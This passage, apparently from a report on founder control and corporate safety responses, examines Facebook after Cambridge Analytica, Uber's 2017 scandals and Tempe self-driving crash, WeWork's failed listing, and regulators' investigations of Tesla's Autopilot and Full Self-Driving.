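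Facebook's rules barred developers from selling user data, but its own design had given the researcher access to the friends' data. The company announced in April 2014 that it would end this access, giving existing apps another year. But the Federal Trade Commission (2019), America's consumer protection agency, alleged that Facebook went on sharing friends' data with outside apps until at least June 2018.

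Facebook knew about the sale of user data to Cambridge Analytica long before the scandal. The Guardian reported on the project on 11 December 2015, and a Facebook employee contacted the researcher and Cambridge Analytica the same day. Within days, both confirmed that the researcher had transferred personality scores to the company, and Facebook told them to delete the data. In June 2016 the researcher disclosed that he had also transferred names, birthdates and other raw data. According to the SEC, more than 30 Facebook employees learned that he had broken the company's rules, including senior managers in the legal, policy and communications groups.

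The company nevertheless kept describing data misuse to investors as something that might happen. In March 2017 its press office told reporters that the investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. Facebook later paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting them, according to the Associated Press' *SEC fines $100M Facebook on disclosing data risk* (2019).

The SEC's complaint describes Facebook as having no procedure for reporting incidents such as the sale to the people who wrote its financial reports. It does not accuse Zuckerberg of hiding the sale. A company could have that weakness whatever its share structure, so Facebook's silence before 2018 is poor evidence about founder control. Its response after March 2018 is better evidence because Zuckerberg directed it himself.

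### The first weeks

On the evening of Friday 16 March 2018, before the newspapers could publish, Facebook acknowledged the sale for the first time and suspended Cambridge Analytica from its platform. Zuckerberg made no public comment until 21 March, when he promised to investigate every app that had once had access to large amounts of data, to restrict developers further, and to tell people whose data had been misused. In April he told Congress that the failure was his mistake.

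Investors reacted quickly. Facebook's shares closed at $185.09 before the announcement and at $159.39 a week later, a fall of about 14%.

### What the other shareholders wanted

At the annual meeting in May 2019, shareholders voted on proposals to appoint an independent chair and to give every share one vote. Roughly 20% of votes cast favoured an independent chair, and roughly 24% favoured equal votes. Zuckerberg controlled about 58% of all votes.

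Those totals understate how unhappy the other shareholders were. If a proposal wins a fraction *s* of the votes cast, and Zuckerberg casts a fraction *z* against it, support among everyone else is

*s*/(1 − *z*)

With *z* at 0.58, support is about 48% for an independent chair and 57% for equal votes. The true figures were higher because some outside shareholders did not vote, which made Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast larger than 58%. Press reports that also excluded other insiders' votes put support among outside shareholders at 68% for an independent chair and 83% for equal votes.

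The proposals still failed because the other shareholders held only about 42% of the votes, too few to win even if all of them had voted in favour. Such proposals are also usually not binding, so a board can decline them even when they pass.

Founder control can slow a safety response only where other shareholders would have pushed for a faster one. The 2019 votes suggest that many would have pushed for change, though not necessarily better privacy. Some may have cared mainly about the share price or opposed unequal voting rights at any company.

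### The 2019 order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, then the largest privacy penalty any company had faced. The agency accused it of breaking a 2012 order that had forbidden it to mislead users about who could see their data. The fine was 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, above the 6% maximum under the EU's Digital Services Act. But investors valued the company at more than $500 billion, so the fine was less than 1% of its market value, far less than the drop in that value in the first week of the scandal.

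The settlement also tried to limit Zuckerberg's authority for 20 years. It required a privacy committee of independent directors, chosen by an independent nominating committee and removable only by a supermajority of the board. The privacy committee approves the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and only it can dismiss them. An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter and must do its own testing instead of relying on what managers say. Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new product before launch and report, within 30 days of discovery, any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users.

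These rules gave some people inside the company protection that Zuckerberg's ordinary employees do not have. The protection is incomplete because his votes still elect the company's directors, including those on the committee.

Zuckerberg must also certify every quarter that the company complies with the privacy programme, and every year that it complies with the order as a whole. A false certification exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties. These penalties are for false statements, not for privacy failures themselves, so he meets this duty if he reports a failure accurately.

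The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. The dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, objected that it did not hold Zuckerberg personally liable. MPR News (2019) reported that some experts had expected the agency to fine him directly or severely limit his authority.

The model of the founder's choice supports the dissenters' concern. A founder with 13% of the equity bears $650 million of a $5 billion fine, and the other shareholders bear $4.35 billion. A personal penalty of $650 million would have put the same pressure on that founder and cost the other shareholders nothing. The committee and the certifications may have mattered more than the fine, since they imposed duties that Zuckerberg could not use his votes to remove.

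In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaching the order. It alleged gaps in the privacy programme and said the company had misled parents about whom children could contact through its Messenger Kids app. The agency proposed to tighten the order by barring Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta denied the accusations and challenged the agency's power to change its terms.

That challenge was still going on in November 2026, three and a half years after the accusation. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. The accusation remains unproven, but the delay reduces the pressure because a company takes a penalty less seriously when it may never come.

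### The Delaware suit

Shareholders also sued to hold Zuckerberg and the other directors financially liable. Karen Sbriglio filed the first derivative complaint on 25 April 2018, less than six weeks after the scandal broke, according to PPC Land. The case later expanded to cover the FTC settlement. The shareholders alleged that the board had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations, then agreed to an inflated fine in return for the agency taking no action against Zuckerberg.

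If true, the second allegation would be a clear example of a private benefit. Suppose a founder with a fraction *a* of the equity can avoid a personal penalty *L* if the company pays an extra amount *X*. The founder's share of the extra payment is *aX*, so the bargain benefits the founder whenever

*X* < *L*/*a*

A founder with 13% of the equity would gain by having the company pay up to $7.70 to avoid each dollar of personal liability. This shows only that Zuckerberg had an incentive to seek such a deal. The directors could also have had good reasons to pay, such as ending the investigation and avoiding a trial.

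The case went to trial on 16 July 2025 and settled a day later, so Zuckerberg did not have to testify. It was the first trial in Delaware of a claim that directors had failed in their duty of oversight under the court's 1996 Caremark ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

The terms became public in November 2025, and the court approved them in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), the directors' insurers would pay $190 million and the shareholders had originally sought $7 billion or more, so the settlement recovered less than 3% of the claim. That money went to the company, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors' Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025). Zuckerberg therefore paid nothing himself and, as a shareholder, shared in the recovery.

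The suit led Meta to agree to strengthen privacy oversight and whistleblower protection, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. The timing of the settlement may also mean that the prospect of testifying pressured the directors in a way that the damages did not. But the timing alone is weak evidence of this, because defendants often settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

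### Whether the promises held

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021, in a case that tested what the company had done about its 2018 promises. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives were wilfully deceptive. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that nine of these concerned the response to Cambridge Analytica.

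After the scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when apps misused their data. In his October order, the judge found that it had notified users about two apps out of thousands (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). He also found that the company had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. He quoted a private email about a change to privacy settings, in which Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook should give users a chance to adjust them, "but obviously don't encourage it".

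Meta's lawyers called the evidence outdated. Schuettler (2026) reported in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* that they argued the state had found only one other data breach in five years of gathering material. If they are right, the restrictions on developers may have worked better than the promise to notify users. The verdict is strong evidence that Facebook misled people about its response, but weaker evidence that large leaks continued.

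The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's fine, with interest at 15% a year. Meta plans to appeal, and legal experts say it has a strong basis for seeking a reduction (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). Even the full amount is a little over 1% of Meta's value of nearly $2 trillion, and an analyst quoted by The Straits Times did not expect it to affect the company's value. The state has also asked for an independent monitor, which could constrain Zuckerberg's decisions more directly than the penalty would. The judge has not yet decided on that request.

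Most other states settled for far less, giving up their claims over Cambridge Analytica for about $459 million as part of a larger agreement with Meta in August 2026. New Mexico's penalty is more than 50 times that sum, so a company in Meta's position would have struggled to predict in 2018 what breaking its promises would cost. A founder who expected the usual outcome had little reason to fear a penalty this large.

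### What secure control made possible

Zuckerberg's conduct in 2018 is also the best evidence that founder control can help a company respond to safety failures. He told investors that Facebook was spending so much on security that it would hurt profits. In July 2018, after the company forecast slower growth and rising costs, its shares fell about 19% in a day. Zuckerberg kept his job and did not change his spending plans.

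He had described this advantage himself a few months earlier. He told Vox in April 2018 that he felt lucky that Facebook was a controlled company and not at the mercy of short-term shareholders. His conduct fits Goshen and Hamdani's theory if that theory is extended to safety.

But when Zuckerberg made the commitment, politicians were already threatening regulation over privacy and Russian interference in the 2016 election, so the spending may have been a response to heavy pressure rather than a sign of foresight. Facebook was also very profitable and could afford it. Ordinary companies seem to invest more in security after a breach too, as Akey and colleagues found, so it is hard to credit founder control with all of the increase.

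The spending and the broken promises may both result from Zuckerberg's secure control. Because no one could dismiss him, he could accept lower profits, and no one inside the company could make him keep his word to users. He spent heavily on a problem he had decided to solve, while the company did little to notify users about misused data, a task that would have drawn more attention to its failures.

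### Scam advertisements

The most recent accusation concerns scam advertisements. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect people from them on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements that users saw billions of times in total. Some used AI-generated images of public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment.

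The European Commission believes that the risk of scams stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments, and that the evidence suggests Meta "failed to learn from previous experiences". The Commission says Meta did not do enough to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically. Users who spotted the scams lacked adequate tools to report them.

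Scam advertisements differ from the Cambridge Analytica case, but in both, Facebook let outsiders who brought it business reach its users with too few checks. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook generally gave developers access to data without screening them, and that its enforcement often depended on whether it made money from them. The Commission now wants Meta to find out who is behind the advertisements it shows.

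The finding is provisional, and Meta can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026) reports that the company "firmly" rejects the finding. The investigation had already taken more than two and a half years.

### Response record

| Point | Facebook after Cambridge Analytica |
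|---|---|
| Time to first action | Told the parties to delete the data within days of the first press report in December 2015. Suspended Cambridge Analytica on 16 March 2018 and promised wider restrictions on developers five days later. |
| Whether the cause was fixed | Partly. Facebook ended apps' access to friends' data, but the FTC alleges that this took until at least June 2018. |
| Whether the fix held | Mixed. New Mexico found one other data breach, but Facebook notified users about only two apps out of thousands. The FTC's claim that Meta breached the 2019 order is unresolved. |
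| What was admitted | Zuckerberg accepted personal responsibility before Congress. The company settled with the FTC and the SEC without admitting their allegations, and it disputes the New Mexico verdict. |
| Who or what changed | Zuckerberg kept his posts and his votes. The FTC's order added a privacy committee, an outside assessor with more power and personal certifications. |

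## Uber in 2017 and WeWork in 2019, where founders with extra votes lost control

Uber, the ride-hailing company, and WeWork, which rents out shared offices, both grew on money from private investors who let the founders keep extra votes. Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in June 2017, and Adam Neumann left as WeWork's in September 2019. Uber is the more useful case for public safety because one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian nine months after Kalanick resigned, allowing a comparison of the company's conduct with and without its founder in charge.

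### How Kalanick held power

Uber's Class B shares carried ten votes each. Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), which the venture capital firm filed against Kalanick in Delaware, put his holding at about 10% of the equity and 16% of the votes. Benchmark, his main opponent, had about 13% of the equity and 20% of the votes. Kalanick therefore never had founder control in the strict sense, and the gap between his share of the votes and his share of the equity was slightly smaller than Benchmark's.

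Kalanick's power came from the board, because the holders of a majority of Class B shares chose most of the directors. He owned about 35% of the class and relied on allies, chiefly his co-founder Garrett Camp and an early employee, Ryan Graves, to reach a majority. Fortune (2017) reported that holders of high-vote shares controlled nine of the eleven board seats.

In June 2016 Kalanick also gained the right to name three directors, and the main investors signed an agreement to vote for whomever he chose. He left the seats empty. If he had filled them, he, Camp, Graves and the three nominees would have made up six of the eleven directors.

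Investors had accepted such terms because they were competing to buy into Uber. Fortune (2014) wrote that a venture capitalist who insisted on tougher terms would probably lose the deal.

### The failures of 2017

On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company. She wrote that the personnel department ignored or punished complaints. Uber hired the law firm of Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate. The same month Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber for allegedly stealing trade secrets.

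On 3 March 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber had for years used software called Greyball to evade regulators. The software identified app users who seemed to be police or city officials, then showed them imaginary cars or none at all to keep them from booking a ride and fining the driver. Five days later Uber said it would stop using Greyball against regulators.

In early June Uber dismissed 20 employees over harassment and other misconduct. Reporters then revealed that an executive had obtained the medical records of a woman whom an Uber driver had raped in India in 2014. She alleged in a lawsuit that Kalanick and others had speculated that she invented the attack to help a rival. Of the failures that came out that year, this one concerned passengers' safety most directly, because Fowler's account was about Uber's own staff and Greyball harmed the public only indirectly.

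Uber published the Holder investigation's recommendations on 13 June. The first was to review Kalanick's responsibilities and reassign some of them. Others were to appoint an independent chair and more independent directors. Kalanick took indefinite leave.

Until then, most investors had backed him or kept quiet. In April, Fortune quoted an investor who wanted to buy more stock. Uber was still gaining riders, so investors had little financial reason to push for a change.

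### The letter

Kalanick's leave did not satisfy Bill Gurley, the Benchmark partner on Uber's board. According to TechCentral, Gurley spent the following weekend collecting investors' signatures for a letter. Two other Benchmark partners handed it to Kalanick at a Chicago hotel on 20 June.

Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces the letter from five investors who held about 40% of Uber's votes and 28% of its stock. They demanded that Kalanick resign immediately and permanently, give two of his three board seats to independent directors, support a board-led search for a successor, and let the company hire an experienced finance chief, which it had lacked for more than two years.

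Kalanick resisted at first. He called Arianna Huffington, a director who had publicly defended him, and she told him the demands were worth considering, according to the Deccan Herald. After hours of argument, he resigned that night.

The signatories could not have voted Kalanick out, because they were short of a majority and the 2016 agreement limited how they could use their votes in board elections. But they could sue him and campaign against him in public. Benchmark later said it had held back from both because Kalanick made written commitments when he resigned. A fraud suit would have exposed him to personal liability, which should matter a lot to a founder with a small stake.

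Kalanick's position was also weaker than Zuckerberg's because it depended on other people's shares. By June many of his executives, fellow directors and friends had turned against him. His mother had died the month before, and he mentioned personal difficulties in his resignation statement. The investors' letter contains no threat to withhold money, so the need for capital was at most one of several reasons he left.

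### The lawsuit and the SoftBank deal

Kalanick kept his votes when he resigned. Two days later, he appointed himself to one of the three board seats he controlled. He then declined to sign the amended voting agreement that would have carried out his promise about the other two.

Benchmark sued Kalanick on 10 August. It alleged that he had obtained the three seats fraudulently by hiding Uber's problems from investors when they approved the seats in 2016. Kalanick denied this. The next day, a group of other shareholders asked Benchmark to leave the board, according to Fortune (2017). In late September, Kalanick filled his two remaining seats without consulting the rest of the board, just before it was due to vote on reducing his power.

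The Japanese investor SoftBank ended the deadlock. It was negotiating to buy a large stake in Uber, and its chief executive said publicly that he might invest in Lyft, Uber's American rival, if the talks failed. On 3 October Uber's directors unanimously approved one vote per share and a larger board, partly to secure what the Los Angeles Times (2017) called a "vital funding round". The changes would take effect only if the deal closed.

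Kalanick voted for the changes, which were softer than an earlier proposal. The directors dropped a rule that would have required two-thirds of shareholders to approve his return as chief executive. He also kept his three board seats, although the board grew from eleven seats to seventeen.

The deal closed in January 2018. SoftBank and its partners put $1.25 billion into Uber and bought about $8 billion of stock from existing shareholders (Newcomer, 2018, *Uber completes sale of $9.3 billion in stock to SoftBank-led group*). Benchmark lost its extra votes too and agreed to drop its suit. Kalanick sold nearly a third of his shares for about $1.4 billion (Fortune, 2018, *SoftBank is Now the Largest Stakeholder in Uber as Deal Closes*).

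Only about 13% of SoftBank's money went to Uber. The rest bought shares from early investors and employees, who could not easily sell them while Uber was private. Shareholders' wish to sell may therefore have helped end the extra votes as much as Uber's need for funds did.

### The Tempe crash

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in September 2017. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, spent 20 months on the case.

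According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

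The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, and by then it was too late. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched this off during tests because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other.

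That left the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting. It found that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" led to several contributing failures.

The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber had also gone from two operators in each car to one, partly to run more cars.

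Uber made that last change in September and October 2017, after Kalanick had gone. The unit dated from 2015, so he probably bears some responsibility for its weak safety practices, but the new management did not correct them and removed one of the remaining safeguards. The investors' four demands had concerned leadership, the board and finance, not the test cars.

Uber responded to the crash quickly and thoroughly. It stopped road tests in every city the next day, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. It commissioned an outside review and did not resume testing on public roads until 20 December, and then only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour.

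Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system alerted both the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Engineers turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and removed the one-second delay. They also changed the software to store an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

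Uber also created a safety department separate from the engineers who built and tested the system. The NTSB judged that these changes had begun to address the deficiencies. Uber had not yet finished a full safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, and expected to complete it by 2024. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

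Uber's record after Kalanick does not show that removing a dominant founder makes a company safer. Its response to the crash was more complete than its response to the scandals of 2017, but a death on a public road also brings more pressure, including a federal investigation, than most scandals do.

### WeWork's failed listing

WeWork took long leases on offices and rented them out for short periods, at a heavy loss. SoftBank's investment in January 2019 valued the company at $47 billion. Unlike Kalanick, Neumann held a majority of the votes himself, through shares with 20 votes each.

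WeWork's listing documents, published in August 2019, showed that the company had lost $1.6 billion the previous year and had rented buildings that Neumann partly owned. Investors were unwilling to buy shares even at a fraction of the earlier valuation. WeWork also needed the listing to get a $6 billion loan, which banks had agreed to make only if it raised at least $3 billion from selling shares.

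Neumann first agreed to cut his votes to ten per share. On 24 September he stepped down as chief executive and accepted three votes per share, which ended his majority. WeWork withdrew the listing within a week. By October it was weeks from running out of cash, and SoftBank took control in a rescue.

SoftBank agreed to pay Neumann a $185 million consulting fee, lend him about $500 million and buy up to $970 million of his shares. It later backed out of the share purchase, and a 2021 settlement cut the purchase roughly in half. The case involved no public safety failure, so it shows only that investors can force out a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

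### Dependence on outside money

Both companies would eventually need outside money, but WeWork needed it much sooner. Uber had $6.6 billion in cash at the end of June 2017 and was spending more than $2 billion a year beyond its income, according to VentureBeat. At that rate, its cash would have lasted about three years. This gave Kalanick and Uber's investors time to negotiate, which may help explain why Uber took seven months after he resigned to end his extra votes, while Neumann lost his majority within weeks.

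A founder's votes cannot make anyone buy new shares. If refusing to give up control would cost the company an amount *D*, a founder with a fraction *a* of the equity loses *aD*. When the private benefit of staying in charge, *B*, is larger than that, investors can still make up the difference with a payment of at least

*B* − *aD*

As a company approaches collapse, *D* approaches the company's whole value and the founder should accept a smaller payment, but Neumann secured a large one. A founder with a majority of votes can block a rescue and so can demand a share of the value it saves, even when blocking it would ruin the founder too.

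Investors can use this pressure only if others do not provide the money instead. The fund overseers who objected to Musk's powers at SpaceX faced a similar difficulty if other investors were willing to buy. Other founders may also turn away a venture capital firm that forces out a founder, a risk that Axios' *Uber after Travis* identified for all five signatories.

### Response record

| Point | Uber's scandals of 2017, mostly under Kalanick | The Tempe crash of 2018, under Khosrowshahi |
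|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Said it would stop using Greyball against regulators within five days. Dismissed 20 employees about 15 weeks after Fowler's account. | Stopped all road tests the next day. |
| Whether the cause was fixed | Partly. Uber replaced its chief executive and changed its board, but the self-driving unit's safety practices remained weak. | Largely. Uber changed the software, the supervision of operators and the organisation of safety staff. |
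| Whether the fix held | Kalanick did not return as chief executive. Whether the workplace reforms lasted is unclear. | Unclear. Uber resumed only limited testing and agreed to sell the unit before the planned completion of its safety system. |
| What was admitted | Kalanick said he needed "leadership help". Uber published the Holder recommendations but not the full findings. | Uber acted on an outside review and gave investigators a detailed account of its changes. |
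| Who or what changed | Kalanick lost his post and his extra votes but kept a board seat. | A new safety department with experienced leaders. Khosrowshahi stayed. |

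## Tesla's Autopilot, a dominant founder without a majority of votes

Elon Musk has led the carmaker Tesla since 2008 without a majority of its votes. Tesla has one class of voting shares, and Musk held about 22% of them when its board approved his 2018 pay plan. He joined in 2004 as the main early investor, a year after two engineers started the company, and a later legal settlement lets him call himself a co-founder. Musk does have a majority of the votes at xAI, so comparing it with Tesla keeps the founder constant while varying his voting control.

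### Control without a majority

Tesla's directors could legally dismiss Musk, and the other shareholders could replace directors who refused to. He has de facto control if neither group would use its power in practice. Delaware's courts had to consider whether he had such control because judges examine a deal much more strictly when a controller is on the other side.

Musk's 2018 pay plan gave him options on 1% of Tesla's shares for each of 12 sets of targets, and Tesla had met them all by early 2023, according to Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2025) in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package*. A shareholder sued, and in 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled the plan, which was worth about $56 billion. The court held that Musk was Tesla's controlling stockholder and had failed to prove that the plan was fair to the company, as O’Connell (2025) recounts in *Current Month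 (December 2025)*.

The court found that Musk controlled the transaction that set his pay because he held a 22% stake, was chief executive, chair and founder, had close ties to the directors who negotiated the pay, and dominated the process that led them to approve it. The finding was limited to that transaction, and the court did not decide who controlled Tesla's choices about Autopilot.

In December 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court restored Musk's pay plan and awarded the shareholder $1. It ruled that cancellation was the wrong remedy and, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package*, did not address whether Musk was a controller. It therefore neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the lower court's finding that he was. That finding may matter little in future, because a holder of 22% falls short of the one-third threshold that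 Delaware adopted in 2025. *Elon Musk’s $56B Tesla pay package restored by Delaware Supreme Court* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that Musk had also moved Tesla's incorporation to Texas after losing in the lower court.

Tesla's other shareholders have shown little wish to restrain Musk. In November 2025 they approved a new pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion in stock (Reuters, 2026). Reuters describes self-driving cars as a central promise behind Tesla's $1.6 trillion market value. Shareholders who are counting on that promise have little reason to demand more caution with self-driving.

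### The crash investigation and the recall

Autopilot combines cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road throughout. Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more advanced Tesla product, also makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Despite its name, it too requires constant supervision.

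The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), America's vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in August 2021. It had identified more than a dozen crashes in which Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles, according to Carrier Management (2023). Within weeks Tesla released a software update that let its cars detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. The update did not address drivers who had stopped paying attention.

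In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it. In 145 it lost traction on a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people, and in all 13 the Tesla had hit something in front of it.

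Many of these crashes were avoidable. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19, at least ten seconds before. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

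NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". In the rival cars the agency tested, lane-keeping paused when the driver adjusted the steering and then resumed. Tesla's Autosteer resisted the driver's hands and then switched off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for implying that the driver was not in control. Tesla automatically collects more crash data than most of its rivals, so the agency did not rely on a simple comparison of reported crashes.

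NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in the last quarter of 2023. On 12 December, 28 months after the investigation opened, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to install a software update with more prominent warnings. According to Teslarati, the update also added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars, based on the totals in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

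Uber stopped all its road tests the day after its self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, while Tesla kept Autopilot available throughout. But Tesla would have had to withdraw a product that customers had bought and that it believed made them safer, while Uber was suspending an experiment.

### Whether the remedy worked

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the crash investigation and opened another into the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury. The agency's first tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had left them out of the recall.

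That inquiry was still open in May 2026, more than two years later. The 20 crashes show that the update did not end the problem, but determining whether crashes became rarer would require the number of miles driven.

Regulators have also questioned other companies' software fixes. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo had properly fixed how its driverless cars behave around school buses. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished its update, according to CBT News. An incomplete remedy at Tesla is therefore weak evidence about Musk in particular.

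### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with a test version of FSD because the software could behave unsafely at intersections (Kiley, *Feds Order Recall of All Autopilot-Equipped Teslas*, 2023). In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into similar behaviour. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Drivers said that FSD had run red lights or steered into oncoming lanes, sometimes with little warning.

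Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. A fix for one intersection does not address the underlying problem unless it also helps elsewhere.

Another investigation, which began in October 2024, concerns FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. In 2021 Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance systems and relying on cameras alone. FSD is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras cannot see well enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine incidents, one of them fatal, and says that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the warning came immediately before impact or not at all.

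The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing a better detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the new system might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the new system or which cars had it.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demanded further evidence from Tesla, including the emails, tests and safety assessments behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". That title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, which the company had abandoned. The document's contents are not public, so it is not yet evidence that Musk or anyone else overruled a warning.

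Tesla sometimes satisfies the regulator. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into a feature that lets owners move their cars by phone, after Tesla updated the software. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes, mostly minor, with no injuries.

Publicity seems to influence what Tesla fixes. Four former employees told Reuters that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. One project followed a video that showed a passenger's watch reflecting light into a camera and blinding it. Five former employees said speeding was common in the footage they reviewed and that engineers and managers gave it low priority. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted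 speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes.

Tesla has kept expanding during these investigations. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The same day NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards.

Fatal crashes have continued too. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a fatal collision in which Tesla's own data showed driver assistance in use. The next month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more such cases. Driver assistance did not necessarily cause these crashes, and Tesla makes the cause harder to judge by withholding many details from the public versions of its crash reports.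 According to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), no other company regularly does this.

### Tesla's figures and its defence

Tesla argues that its systems prevent far more crashes than they cause. In early 2026 it reported 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. On its website, Tesla puts the average American driver's rate at one every 660,000 miles, which would make FSD eight times safer.

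Much of that gap comes from how Tesla compares crashes. Reuters found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of them less severe. A former NHTSA statistician compared only airbag crashes in both groups, which cut an earlier tenfold advantage to about threefold. Even that figure overstates FSD's advantage, because Teslas average 4.1 years old and American vehicles overall 12.8, and newer cars of any make have better safety features.

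Tesla made a better comparison when it sought approval in Europe. Tesla's *Article 39* compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have their active safety features on, which removes the difference in age between Teslas and other cars. Major collisions were 40 to 69% less frequent with FSD, depending on the type of road. But Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD when conditions are easier. The result also measures the software and a supervising human together, so it does not show how safe FSD would be alone.

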